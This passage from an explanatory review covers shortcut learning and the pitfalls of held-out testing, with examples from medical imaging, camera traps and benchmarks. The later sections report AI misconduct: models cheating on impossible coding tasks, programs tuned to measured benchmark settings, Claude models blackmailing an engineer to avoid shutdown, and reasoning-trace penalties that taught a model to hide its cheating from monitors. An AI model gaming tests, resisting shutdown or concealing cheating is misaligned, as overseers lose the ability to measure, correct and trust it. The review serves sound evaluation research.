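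In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in the written explanation that the image was missing but still named melanoma in the separate diagnosis field. A program that read only that field would have received a diagnosis, while a person checking the explanations might have counted these responses as refusals. Vohra also points out that melanoma is more common in older white men, so the experiment can't show whether these diagnoses, made without an image, reflect a harmful bias or a correct estimate of how common the disease is.

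### Altered answer options and marks on the image

Multiple-choice questions also contain cues. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models different parts of 7,706 medical questions from six benchmarks. They then assembled a set of 1,000 questions, also called MedQA-MM, from which they had tried to remove shortcuts. The table gives average accuracy.

| What the model received | Six benchmarks | MedQA-MM |
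|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 26.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 5.2% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 28.5% |
| Options only | 29.7% | 12.3% |

On the original benchmarks, adding the image to the question and options raised accuracy by less than 9 points. Outside medicine, *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) reports that 14 models given only the text scored on average 16 points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

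The text of MedQA-MM may still contain cues, even though models score low without the images. Random guessing would score roughly 20 per cent, so a model that scores 5 per cent from the text is either declining to answer or being led towards wrong options. Wang and colleagues selected questions partly for their difficulty and their dependence on the image, which probably favoured questions with misleading wording. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which may have had a similar effect. On the remaining questions from one benchmark, which had five options each, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4 per cent with the images.

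Wang and colleagues edited answer options to test whether models use particular cues. In 306 questions, the right answer was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. Making the options more alike in length and specificity lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. Models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.9 points less often, so the questions had not simply become harder overall. However, the edits may also have made some wrong answers more plausible. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points when the researchers removed giveaway words such as "always" and "never" from wrong options, and by 4.8 points when they evened out wording about location or direction.

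A model may rely on such cues only when it lacks better evidence. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes a test on 175 medical questions that needed both image and text. Without the images, shuffling the answer options lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points for GPT-5, 4.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.3 for OpenAI's o3. With the images, shuffling left most models' accuracy about the same or slightly higher. The drops are small, since 5.7 points is ten questions, but they occurred in all three models.

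Images contain cues too, such as arrows drawn by doctors. When Wang and colleagues erased such marks from 200 images, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell by 3.6 points. The marks often appeared in other models' explanations, but those models were nearly as accurate without them, so a model does not necessarily depend on a cue that appears in its explanation.

Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, searched for cues without choosing them in advance. They used a separate image-and-text model to score how well each skin photograph matched about 20,000 common English words and some medical terms. They then measured how strongly the features linked to each word affected the tested model's judgement that a lesion was malignant. The words "tattoo" and "purpura" ranked high, but the matching photographs mostly showed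 doctors' blue or purple ink marks, the same cue as in D'Amour and colleagues' skin-cancer example.

To confirm the finding, the researchers added ink marks to pictures of plain skin. The marks made OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small open model, more likely to judge the skin malignant. When the prompt included worked examples, the marks affected its judgement only on darker skin. A shortcut in a language model can therefore depend on the prompt as well as on training, so testing with a single prompt may miss it. The method behind the original finding needs access to a model's internal calculations, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

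### Shortcut or reasonable reading?

Tests on language models have a further problem, because an odd response may be a reasonable reading of an unclear prompt. For example, Arghal and colleagues' prompt includes a paragraph about keys that begins with the word "Important" and states that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. Collecting the key is still a mistake, because the same prompt asks for the fewest possible steps and the grid contains no door. But the emphasis on keys may have caused the mistake, without any influence from games in the training data. The researchers could check by deleting the paragraph in one test and, in another, keeping it but calling the object a "stone". If the agent stopped collecting the object only when the paragraph was deleted, the prompt would be the more likely cause.

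A tester can also spell out the intended reading of the task and repeat the test. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 per cent of a set of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0 per cent when told not to cheat. The cheating that remained went against an explicit instruction. Some of the original cheating may have come from uncertainty about what the user would accept, but the drop doesn't prove this, because the instruction could also have worked as a reminder or helped the model recognise that it was in a test.

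Telling a model that the image is missing also changes the results. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks Asadi and colleagues tried when they told it that it had no image and asked it to guess than when they withheld the image without comment. They infer that the model works in a different mode when it behaves as if an image were present. Alternatively, it may just answer more cautiously after being told that something is missing. Benchmark designers often tell models that there is no image in order to find questions they can answer without one, and this evidence suggests that the method will miss some of those questions.

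Vohra's prompts were misleading in a different way, since they stated that an image was attached. A model could reasonably have believed this, although the response form made it easy to decline by including a field for whether an image was present and allowing an empty diagnosis. The change from "mole" to "lesion" is stronger evidence that the model was not just trusting the user. A model that trusted the user enough to diagnose an unseen mole should not refuse every time the prompt calls it a lesion.

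Yang and colleagues also tested the same model before the training that introduced the cue, a control that most testers of commercial models lack. That earlier model searched on only 0.1 per cent of GSM8K problems with the web-index tag. If the tag were a natural request to search, the earlier model should have responded to it too.

If there is no earlier copy, a tester can give people the same prompt, much as Blüml and colleagues tested people on their altered Atari games. If nearly everyone ignores the spare key, an agent that collects it has made a mistake. If people disagree about what the prompt asks for, the test has no clear right answer, and the tester should rewrite the prompt before counting any response as a shortcut.

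## Evidence from held-out benchmarks collected in the field

Designers of field benchmarks collect data from several real places, such as hospitals or nature reserves, then train systems on some of the places and test them on the others. This is more realistic than freezing the opponent in Pong or swapping two bowls on a table, but researchers can't choose exactly what changes, because everything that differs between the places changes at once.

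### New camera sites

Biologists count wild animals with camera traps, which take a picture when they sense heat or movement. Each camera stays in one place, so its pictures share a background, and a network can learn the background along with the animal. To measure this, Beery, Van Horn and Perona used 57,868 pictures from 20 randomly chosen cameras in the American Southwest in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). They trained a network on pictures from ten of the sites, tested it on nine others, and used the remaining site to decide when to stop training.

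They also needed a fair test at the familiar sites, so they trained on pictures from even-numbered days and tested on pictures from odd-numbered days. Training on earlier months and testing on later ones would have mixed in seasonal changes in plants and animals.

The network misidentified 19 per cent of animals at familiar sites and 41 per cent at new ones. The background was an obvious possible cause, so the researchers trained another network on pictures cropped to the animal. Its error was 8 per cent at familiar sites and 20 per cent at new ones. The gap fell from 22 percentage points to 12, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites. Cropping does not isolate the effect of the background, because it also makes the animal larger and leaves some background in the picture. The cameras also differ in angle and lighting, with some using infrared at night and others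 a white flash.

The overall mix of animals was similar at familiar and new sites, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. But the mix varied from site to site, which makes the background a useful cue. If one camera photographs mostly coyotes, a network can do well there by linking the background with coyotes.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected field datasets of this kind in *WILDS*. Its wildlife dataset, iWildCam, has 243 camera sites for training, 32 for validation and 48 for testing, according to *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023). Tests that cross whole regions are harder to interpret because a network can't name a species that was missing from its training data, whether or not it uses shortcuts. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attribute the sharp drops in performance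 across regions to unfamiliar species as well as unfamiliar backgrounds.

### New hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues describe the pneumonia program that learned to recognise hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and an Indiana network, all in the United States. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana ones. They scored each model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

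A model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals but 0.815 in Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The combined score can be higher than both because most of the pneumonia patients came from Mount Sinai and most of the others from NIH, so a model can separate many of the patients with pneumonia from those without it by recognizing the hospital. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861.

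Erasing the metal token would not have removed the shortcut, because a network could still identify the hospital from other parts of the image. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for over 99.9 per cent of X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. When they divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

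The best evidence that the models used the hospital as a cue comes from an experiment on the training data. The researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Five per cent of the patients in every set had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
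|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did at the hospitals it was trained on, but none of this gain carried over to Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the differences between rows in the last column could be due to chance. The gap between the two columns is too large to be due to chance in every row except the balanced one.

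A model trained and tested at a single hospital could still learn a shortcut. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 test cases. The departments used different manufacturers' machines, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1 per cent on the wards and 32.8 per cent in the emergency department.

### Shortcuts that travel to the new hospital

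The link between hospital and disease was even stronger in early programs for detecting COVID-19. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) tested models trained on data assembled in a common way, with all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The models did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

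The researchers then directly tested one suspected cue, the small markers that show left and right on X-rays, whose style differed between the sources. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the models' predictions moved towards the diagnosis that usually went with the new marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so the damage from editing can't explain the result.

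DeGrave and colleagues also warn that good performance at a new hospital may come from shortcuts that work there too. In both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images. They conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The half of the performance that disappeared in Spain supports part of this conclusion, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from these shortcuts.

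### Varying how strongly a network encodes age

Age is a difficult attribute to test because it may be a shortcut or a legitimate guide to the risk of disease, and nobody can erase it from an X-ray. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, instead vary how much information about age a network keeps:

1. Train a network to detect a disease, and give it a second output that predicts the patient's age.
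2. Adjust how the second output affects training, so that it pushes the shared layers either to keep information about age or to discard it.
3. Repeat this with 25 settings and five seeds, which gives 125 networks.
4. Freeze each network and train a simple predictor of age on its features. A smaller error means that the network encodes age more strongly.
5. Measure how much the network's rates of correct detections and false alarms vary with the patient's age.
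6. Check whether the networks that encode age more strongly also perform less evenly across ages.

A consistent relationship in the last step indicates a shortcut, which Brown and colleagues define as an effect of the attribute that makes results less fair without making them much more accurate. This definition is narrower than the one used for the delivery robot because it allows proper uses of age.

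The researchers tested the method on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and changed the link between age and disease by leaving out some patients. They also tested for race-based shortcuts in detecting enlarged hearts and age-based shortcuts in recognising acne. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with less even performance.

| Condition and attribute | Correlation | p-value |
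|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data (3-year average age gap) | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, gap widened to 11 years | 0.67 | under 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, gap removed | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart and race | 0.47 | under 0.001 |
| Acne and age (19-year gap) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The effusion results are what a working test should produce, since the signal grew when the researchers strengthened the cue and disappeared when they removed it. The researchers also conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main reason for the acne model's uneven performance, but this is less secure because the acne model's correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data.

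The study also shows why finding an attribute inside a network isn't enough to show that it relies on a shortcut. Some networks trained on the balanced data encoded age about as strongly as some trained on the widened data, with age-prediction errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Yet performance varied by an average of 1.6 per cent per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data and 47 per cent in those trained on widened data.

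### The puzzle of accuracy on the line

The hospital studies suggest that shortcuts are a serious problem, but comparisons of many models seem to suggest otherwise. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reported that models that were more accurate on data like their training data were usually also more accurate on shifted data. The relationship was strong for several kinds of data, including satellite images and the animal photos in iWildCam.

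If a shortcut raises ordinary accuracy but lowers accuracy after a shift, models that rely on it more should do better on the first measure and worse on the second. A graph of one against the other should then slope down. The graphs sloped up, so some researchers inferred that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) added to this impression by showing that, across seven datasets, carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as methods designed to cope with new conditions.

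An upward slope shows that the models keep roughly the same order, but they may all have lost accuracy. For example, if one model falls from 80 to 55 per cent and another from 90 to 65, the second is still ahead although both have lost 25 points. The network that Beery and colleagues tested could lie on such a line even though its error doubled.

### New places where the shortcut still works

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks change the surroundings but don't change the cue's relation to the label enough to make the shortcut harmful.

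Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, makes the argument easy to check. The task is to tell low digits from high ones. In the usual version, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that reads every digit's shape correctly scores 75 per cent. In one training domain, colour matches the label 90 per cent of the time, so following colour scores 90. If a model follows colour in a share w of pictures and shape in the rest, and colour matches the label in c per cent of pictures, then:

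accuracy = (1 − w) × 75 + w × c

| Colour matches the label in | Follows shape (w = 0) | Follows each half the time (w = 0.5) | Follows colour (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of pictures (training) | 75% | 82.5% | 90% |
| 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 80% |
| 70% | 75% | 72.5% | 70% |
| 10% | 75% | 42.5% | 10% |

A tester who used the 80 per cent domain as the new place would see accuracy on the line. The model that relies most on colour would rank first in both domains, so the test would favour the shortcut. At 70 per cent, colour still correlates with the label in the same direction but is less reliable than shape, so the order reverses. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper from the same team, states the general condition that the cue's link to the label must reverse or become sufficiently weak.

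*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested standard methods on Colored MNIST. They were accurate in domains where colour matched the label 90 or 80 per cent of the time, but did poorly where it matched only 10 per cent of the time. Adding a training domain with a 70 per cent match left a large gap between the worst domain and the typical one. Adding one with a 20 per cent match made the gap much smaller. More varied training data therefore helped only when it included enough examples where colour pointed to the wrong label.

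Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the leading benchmarks they examined. They call these benchmarks misspecified for measuring resistance to shortcuts. Such a benchmark may still predict performance well in places where the cue remains reliable. An upward line doesn't prove that the cue stayed reliable, because models that all depend on it equally would keep the same ranking even after a harmful shift.

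### What a 95 per cent average can hide

In some benchmarks, the cue is misleading in a minority of cases. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise a collapsed lung partly by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Patients with a tube don't need the diagnosis, so the model is least useful for untreated patients, who need it most.

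Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients. Model A relies heavily on the tube, and model B relies mostly on the lung.

| Group | Patients | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube | 160 | 158 (99%) | 144 (90%) |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 40 | 8 (20%) | 32 (80%) |
| No collapsed lung, tube | 20 | 8 (40%) | 17 (85%) |
| No collapsed lung, no tube | 780 | 776 (99%) | 741 (95%) |
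| All patients | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 934 (93.4%) |

Model A has the better average, but its worst-group accuracy is 20 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for model B. Splitting the results by diagnosis alone would not reveal this, since model A detects 166 of the 200 collapsed lungs, or 83 per cent. The tester has to split the results by both diagnosis and cue, and needs enough patients in each group. Model A was correct for only 8 of the 40 patients in its worst group, so its true accuracy there could be anywhere from about 10 to 35 per cent.

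Another limit of worst-group accuracy is that researchers can calculate it only for a cue they have already identified and recorded for every patient.

### Searching for the hidden cases

In the example, the model with the better average does worse on the 60 patients for whom the tube points to the wrong answer. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such cases without knowing the cue. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

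1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from the same source.
2. Run all the models on the shifted data and record which cases each one gets right.
3. Choose how many cases, S, to select.
4. Give every shifted case a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights in small steps to minimise r + λ(S − total weight)². Here r is the correlation between the models' ordinary accuracy and their accuracy on the weighted cases. The second term keeps the selection close to size S.
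5. Repeat this for different values of S, and look for the largest selection with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

In such a selection, the models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do worse. The table shows the largest selection found for each dataset. The rank correlation uses only the models' order, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Shifted data | Share of cases selected | Correlation, all cases | Correlation, selected cases | Rank correlation, selected cases |
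|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Objects from another photo collection | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, new camera site | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

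Only the chest X-ray selection included more than half of the data, so the overall correlation of 0.85 for the X-rays depended on the remaining 23 per cent of cases. A smaller selection of 30,000 X-rays, or 42 per cent, had a correlation of −0.99. At the new camera site, the selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the rejected ones included centred bobcats in daylight.

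The researchers report that outliers do not change their conclusions, and the rank correlations support this for most datasets. But for the sketches and hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models may have produced the negative result.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said in Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations support a weaker claim, because a value of −0.46 means that better models tended to do worse on the selected X-rays, not that the best model did worst.

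### Could the search create what it finds?

If 50 people guess the results of 10,000 coin tosses, someone who later picks which 1,000 tosses to count can make almost any of the 50 look like the best guesser. OODSelect allows a similar kind of selection, because it picks from thousands of cases after the models have been scored on each one.

Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by using 60 per cent of the models to select the cases, 20 per cent to tune the method, and the remaining 20 per cent to calculate the final correlations. In the coin example, the chosen tosses would show no pattern with 50 new guessers. The correlations here stayed negative with new models, so the selections do not merely reflect the first models' lucky and unlucky guesses. Because the models might still have shared quirks of design, the researchers repeated the test with separate families of networks for selection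 and testing. This changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusion.

They also compared the selections with random cases, where the correlation stayed strongly positive, and with the cases that most models got wrong. For small sets of these hard cases, the correlation was often exactly zero, but this is weak evidence because if every model fails every case, there are no differences in accuracy to correlate. Larger sets give a better comparison. Among the 30,000 hardest X-rays, the correlation was 0.26, compared with −0.99 for the selection of the same size, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlation.

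These controls show that the pattern is real, but not that a shortcut causes it. Wrong labels could produce the same pattern. If an X-ray with a visible abnormality is labelled "no finding", a model that detects the abnormality is scored as wrong and a model that misses it is scored as right. Better models would then score worse on such X-rays, and new models would repeat the result. Different labelling rules could have a similar effect, and the X-ray sources did use different rules. Mistakes in the training labels could also be the cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that noisy data can reverse the relationship when models come to depend on irrelevant features and the shift moves those features in the wrong direction.

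There is limited evidence about what the selected examples have in common. Selections of different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict, which suggests that the examples share something. Among the X-rays, a category of disease in the lining of the lungs appeared in 68 per cent of the selected cases and 61 per cent of all cases, a difference too small to identify a cue. The researchers also asked language and vision models what set the selected pictures apart. The answers included "frost" and "motion blur", but the results were inconsistent.

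The selections may also be specific to the kind of model that produced them. Image-and-text models not trained for these tasks showed positive correlations on the selected cases, from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the models resist shortcuts. Their training data may have included both the ordinary and the shifted data, or neither.

To find out whether a shortcut is responsible, a tester could have radiologists relabel a sample of the selected X-rays without seeing the original labels. If the pattern remained with the new labels, she could look for cues in those X-rays and change them one at a time, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the left and right markers.

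## What goes wrong when the held-out test guides training or is recognised

A crossed test or a test at a new hospital can give a fair measurement the first time it is used. Its scores are less reliable if engineers use them to choose or retrain a system, or if the system recognises the test and behaves differently.

Suppose the robot company trains 20 robots with different settings and tests each in 100 crossed rooms, and that each robot would succeed in half of such rooms in the long run. By chance, individual scores will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will score about 59 per cent on average. If the company picks that robot and reports 59 per cent, it overstates the robot's ability, because the robot would score about 50 per cent in 100 new rooms. This happens even if the rooms are well designed and no robot has trained in them.

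### Choosing a model by its score in new conditions

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz examined this problem in 2020 for image classifiers that are trained on several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and then tested on another. Some earlier researchers did not explain how they chose settings such as the learning rate, so they might have used the test data to choose them. To compare methods fairly, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a shared testing program called DomainBed. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain, used three rules to choose among them, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

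The next table shows average accuracy in the new domain for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that looks for features a single final layer can use equally well in every training domain.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Ordinary, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
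| Each training domain left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Cases from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

In the three domains of Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label correctly 90, 80 and 10 per cent of the time, while shape does so 75 per cent of the time in every domain. Suppose a network trains on two domains, is tested on the other, and uses whichever feature is more reliable in training. If the 10 per cent domain is used for training, the network will use shape and score 75 per cent on the test domain. If the 10 per cent domain is the test, it will use colour and score 10 per cent. Its average across the three possible test domains is about 53 per cent, close to the figure in the first row of the table.

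A network that always followed shape would average 75 per cent, and IRM came close with 70.2 per cent. But it did so well only when the researchers chose its settings using cases from the test domain, and so could see which settings suppressed colour. They measured the final accuracy on other pictures from that domain, so the improvement there was real. An engineer with no labelled pictures from the new domain could not have chosen the settings this way.

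Ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods, none of which beat its average by more than one point under any of the three rules. Fair selection was only part of the reason. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, more varied alterations of the training pictures, careful tuning and, for one dataset, more data. They note that the competing methods might benefit from the same improvements.

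"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" recommends that researchers specify, as part of each method, a rule for choosing among trained models, label any result that used test data for this choice, and limit access to those data. Its experiments allowed 20 checks of the test score per method and did not use that score to decide when to stop training. The paper also mentions adding random noise to each reported score so that repeated checks reveal less about the particular test cases.

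Avoiding the test data creates another difficulty if the remaining data contain few exceptions to the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods for correcting shortcuts when data were scarce and the cue nearly always matched the label. They chose settings using validation data with the same imbalance as the training data, and found that the shortage of exceptions made the choice of models and settings unreliable. Earlier studies had often used validation data with plenty of exceptions, which made the methods look easier to apply than they are.

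For example, suppose a validation set contains only four pictures of waterbirds on land. In the long run, network A would recognise 75 per cent of such birds and network B 50 per cent. On four pictures, B scores higher than A 13 per cent of the time and ties 22 per cent of the time. If an engineer compares 20 networks as poor as B and their errors are independent, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one gets all four right. Choosing by worst-group accuracy would then favour a network whose accuracy came from luck.

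Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method in Delzer and Bender's comparison. It alters training pictures just enough to change the network's answer, then adds them to the training set to break the link between cue and label. Most of the other methods required the exceptions to that link to be identified, and an automatic tool for finding them worked poorly when they were very rare or the features were complex. Even when the altered pictures improve training, an engineer needs enough real exceptions to check the result.

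### How many looks a test can bear

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) gives a formula for how much repeated use weakens a test. Suppose engineers repeatedly ask whether a new version scores higher than the current one. Each yes-or-no answer can influence the next version, so after k answers there are about 2^k possible histories, any of which might end in a lucky score. For scores between 0 and 1, the following number of test cases is enough to limit the overstatement to r with a failure risk of β:

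n = [(k + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/β)] ÷ (2r²)

For a margin of 10 percentage points and a 5 per cent risk, the formula gives:

| Yes-or-no comparisons | Test cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 220 |
| 10 | 530 |
| 100 | 3,650 |
| 1,000 | 34,800 |

Detailed feedback makes a test unreliable much sooner. Gallego calculates that ten rounds of exact scores on three settings would require about 67,000 cases for the same guarantee. The formula allows for the worst possible strategy, so ordinary engineers will usually do less damage. But the formula covers only new cases from the same source as the test, so it does not help with a shortcut that works in every test case.

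### Programs tuned to the settings that counted

Gallego also studied language models that improve a program by repeatedly testing it. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rewrote graphics-processor programs for ten scientific and twelve cryptographic tasks. In each round, a model proposed a new version, and the system kept that version if it scored higher on a few measured settings, such as particular data sizes. Only the final version ran on a held-out setting.

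In 53 runs, the final program was at least 5 per cent faster than the original on the measured settings. In 16 of these, it sped up by less than 5 per cent on the held-out setting or gave wrong results there. The table shows some of these failures.

| Model and task | What changed in the held-out setting | Speed on measured settings, relative to original | Speed on held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|
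| Opus, sumcheck | Degree 3 instead of 2, and different arithmetic | 8.14 times | 0.90 times |
| GPT-5.5, 3D Fourier transform | A different grid size | 2.95 times | 0.23 times |
| Opus, binary multiplication | 15 copies of a subroutine instead of 3 | 2.10 times | 0.34 times |
| Opus, statistical sampling | A different number of dimensions | 10.6 times | Wrong results |
| Gemini, sorting values into buckets | Values concentrated in a few buckets | 6.87 times | 1.02 times |

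Nobody had asked the models to game the test. In nine of the 16 failures, the model tuned the program to the measured settings and neglected others. Two programs contained errors that appeared only outside the measured settings, and three used a general strategy that suited only the measured data. The last two failures were harmless because the original program was already close to the hardware's limit. The other 14 failures, 26 per cent of the 53 apparent wins, reflected tuning to the test. This rate is approximate because Gallego ran each combination of model and task only once, on one type of chip.

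The sumcheck result shows why an instruction not to game the test may not help. The task description prohibited hard-coding the measured values. Opus complied by having the program read the degree at runtime, but gave it a fast path for degree 2 and a slow one for every other degree.

Keeping the held-out setting secret worked better. Three of the cryptographic task descriptions revealed it by mistake, and four programs included a special route for it. Those programs passed, so the 16 failures understate how often the models tuned programs to particular settings. When Gallego repeated the three tasks without revealing the setting, none of the programs had a special route. One that had run at 2.31 times the original speed on the held-out setting now ran at 0.68 times. The overall pass rate stayed about the same, so secrecy mattered mainly where the held-out setting required different arithmetic.

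Keeping the held-out setting secret doesn't help if a model can guess it. One program had a special code path for a standard, publicly known output size. Gallego therefore recommends tests that a model can't guess from a short list, such as an unusual distribution of data or a grid size that isn't a power of two. The test must also measure the quality that matters, which in this case was speed. Eight of the nine programs tuned to measured settings gave correct results on the held-out setting but ran more slowly than the original, so a test of correctness alone would have missed the slowdown.

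### Training on cases like the test

Training on cases similar to a test can improve the score without fixing the wider problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Anthropic in which Claude models, given fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, whose size they measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

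| Further training | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model also explains its values | 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of dilemmas with explanations | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 1% |

The last two sets did equally well on this test, but the advice produced the best overall result on a separate automated audit of other kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. Two released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

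Explaining the reasons lowered misbehaviour on the original test from 15 to 3 per cent. The advice also needed good explanations to work. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19 per cent instead of 1. But the 85 million tokens of dilemmas contained explanations too, and the model trained on them did worse on the audit than the one trained on advice. The advice must therefore have had some other advantage, perhaps that it was less like the test.

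Another experiment by Anthropic isolates the effect of explanation more cleanly. Researchers trained models on documents describing different values, then trained them all on the same examples of cheese preferences. Each model then expressed preferences on unrelated subjects, such as art and transport, that fitted the values in its own documents. The cheese examples were the same, so the documents must have changed what the models learned from them.

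A separate audit is a good remedy for training on the test, but it can also become less reliable if developers compare many training sets by their audit scores and keep the best. They then need another audit, which played no part in those choices, to measure the final model. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that even their broader audit covers a finite set of failures and cannot rule out others.

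### Penalising the warning sign

Developers also monitor models by reading their written reasoning, which can reveal cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used in any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. According to the main results, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent over the course of training, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

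As a rough illustration, suppose the model cheated 100 times at the start and 126 times at the end. Cheating it didn't mention would have risen from 11 cases to 46, and cheating it discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

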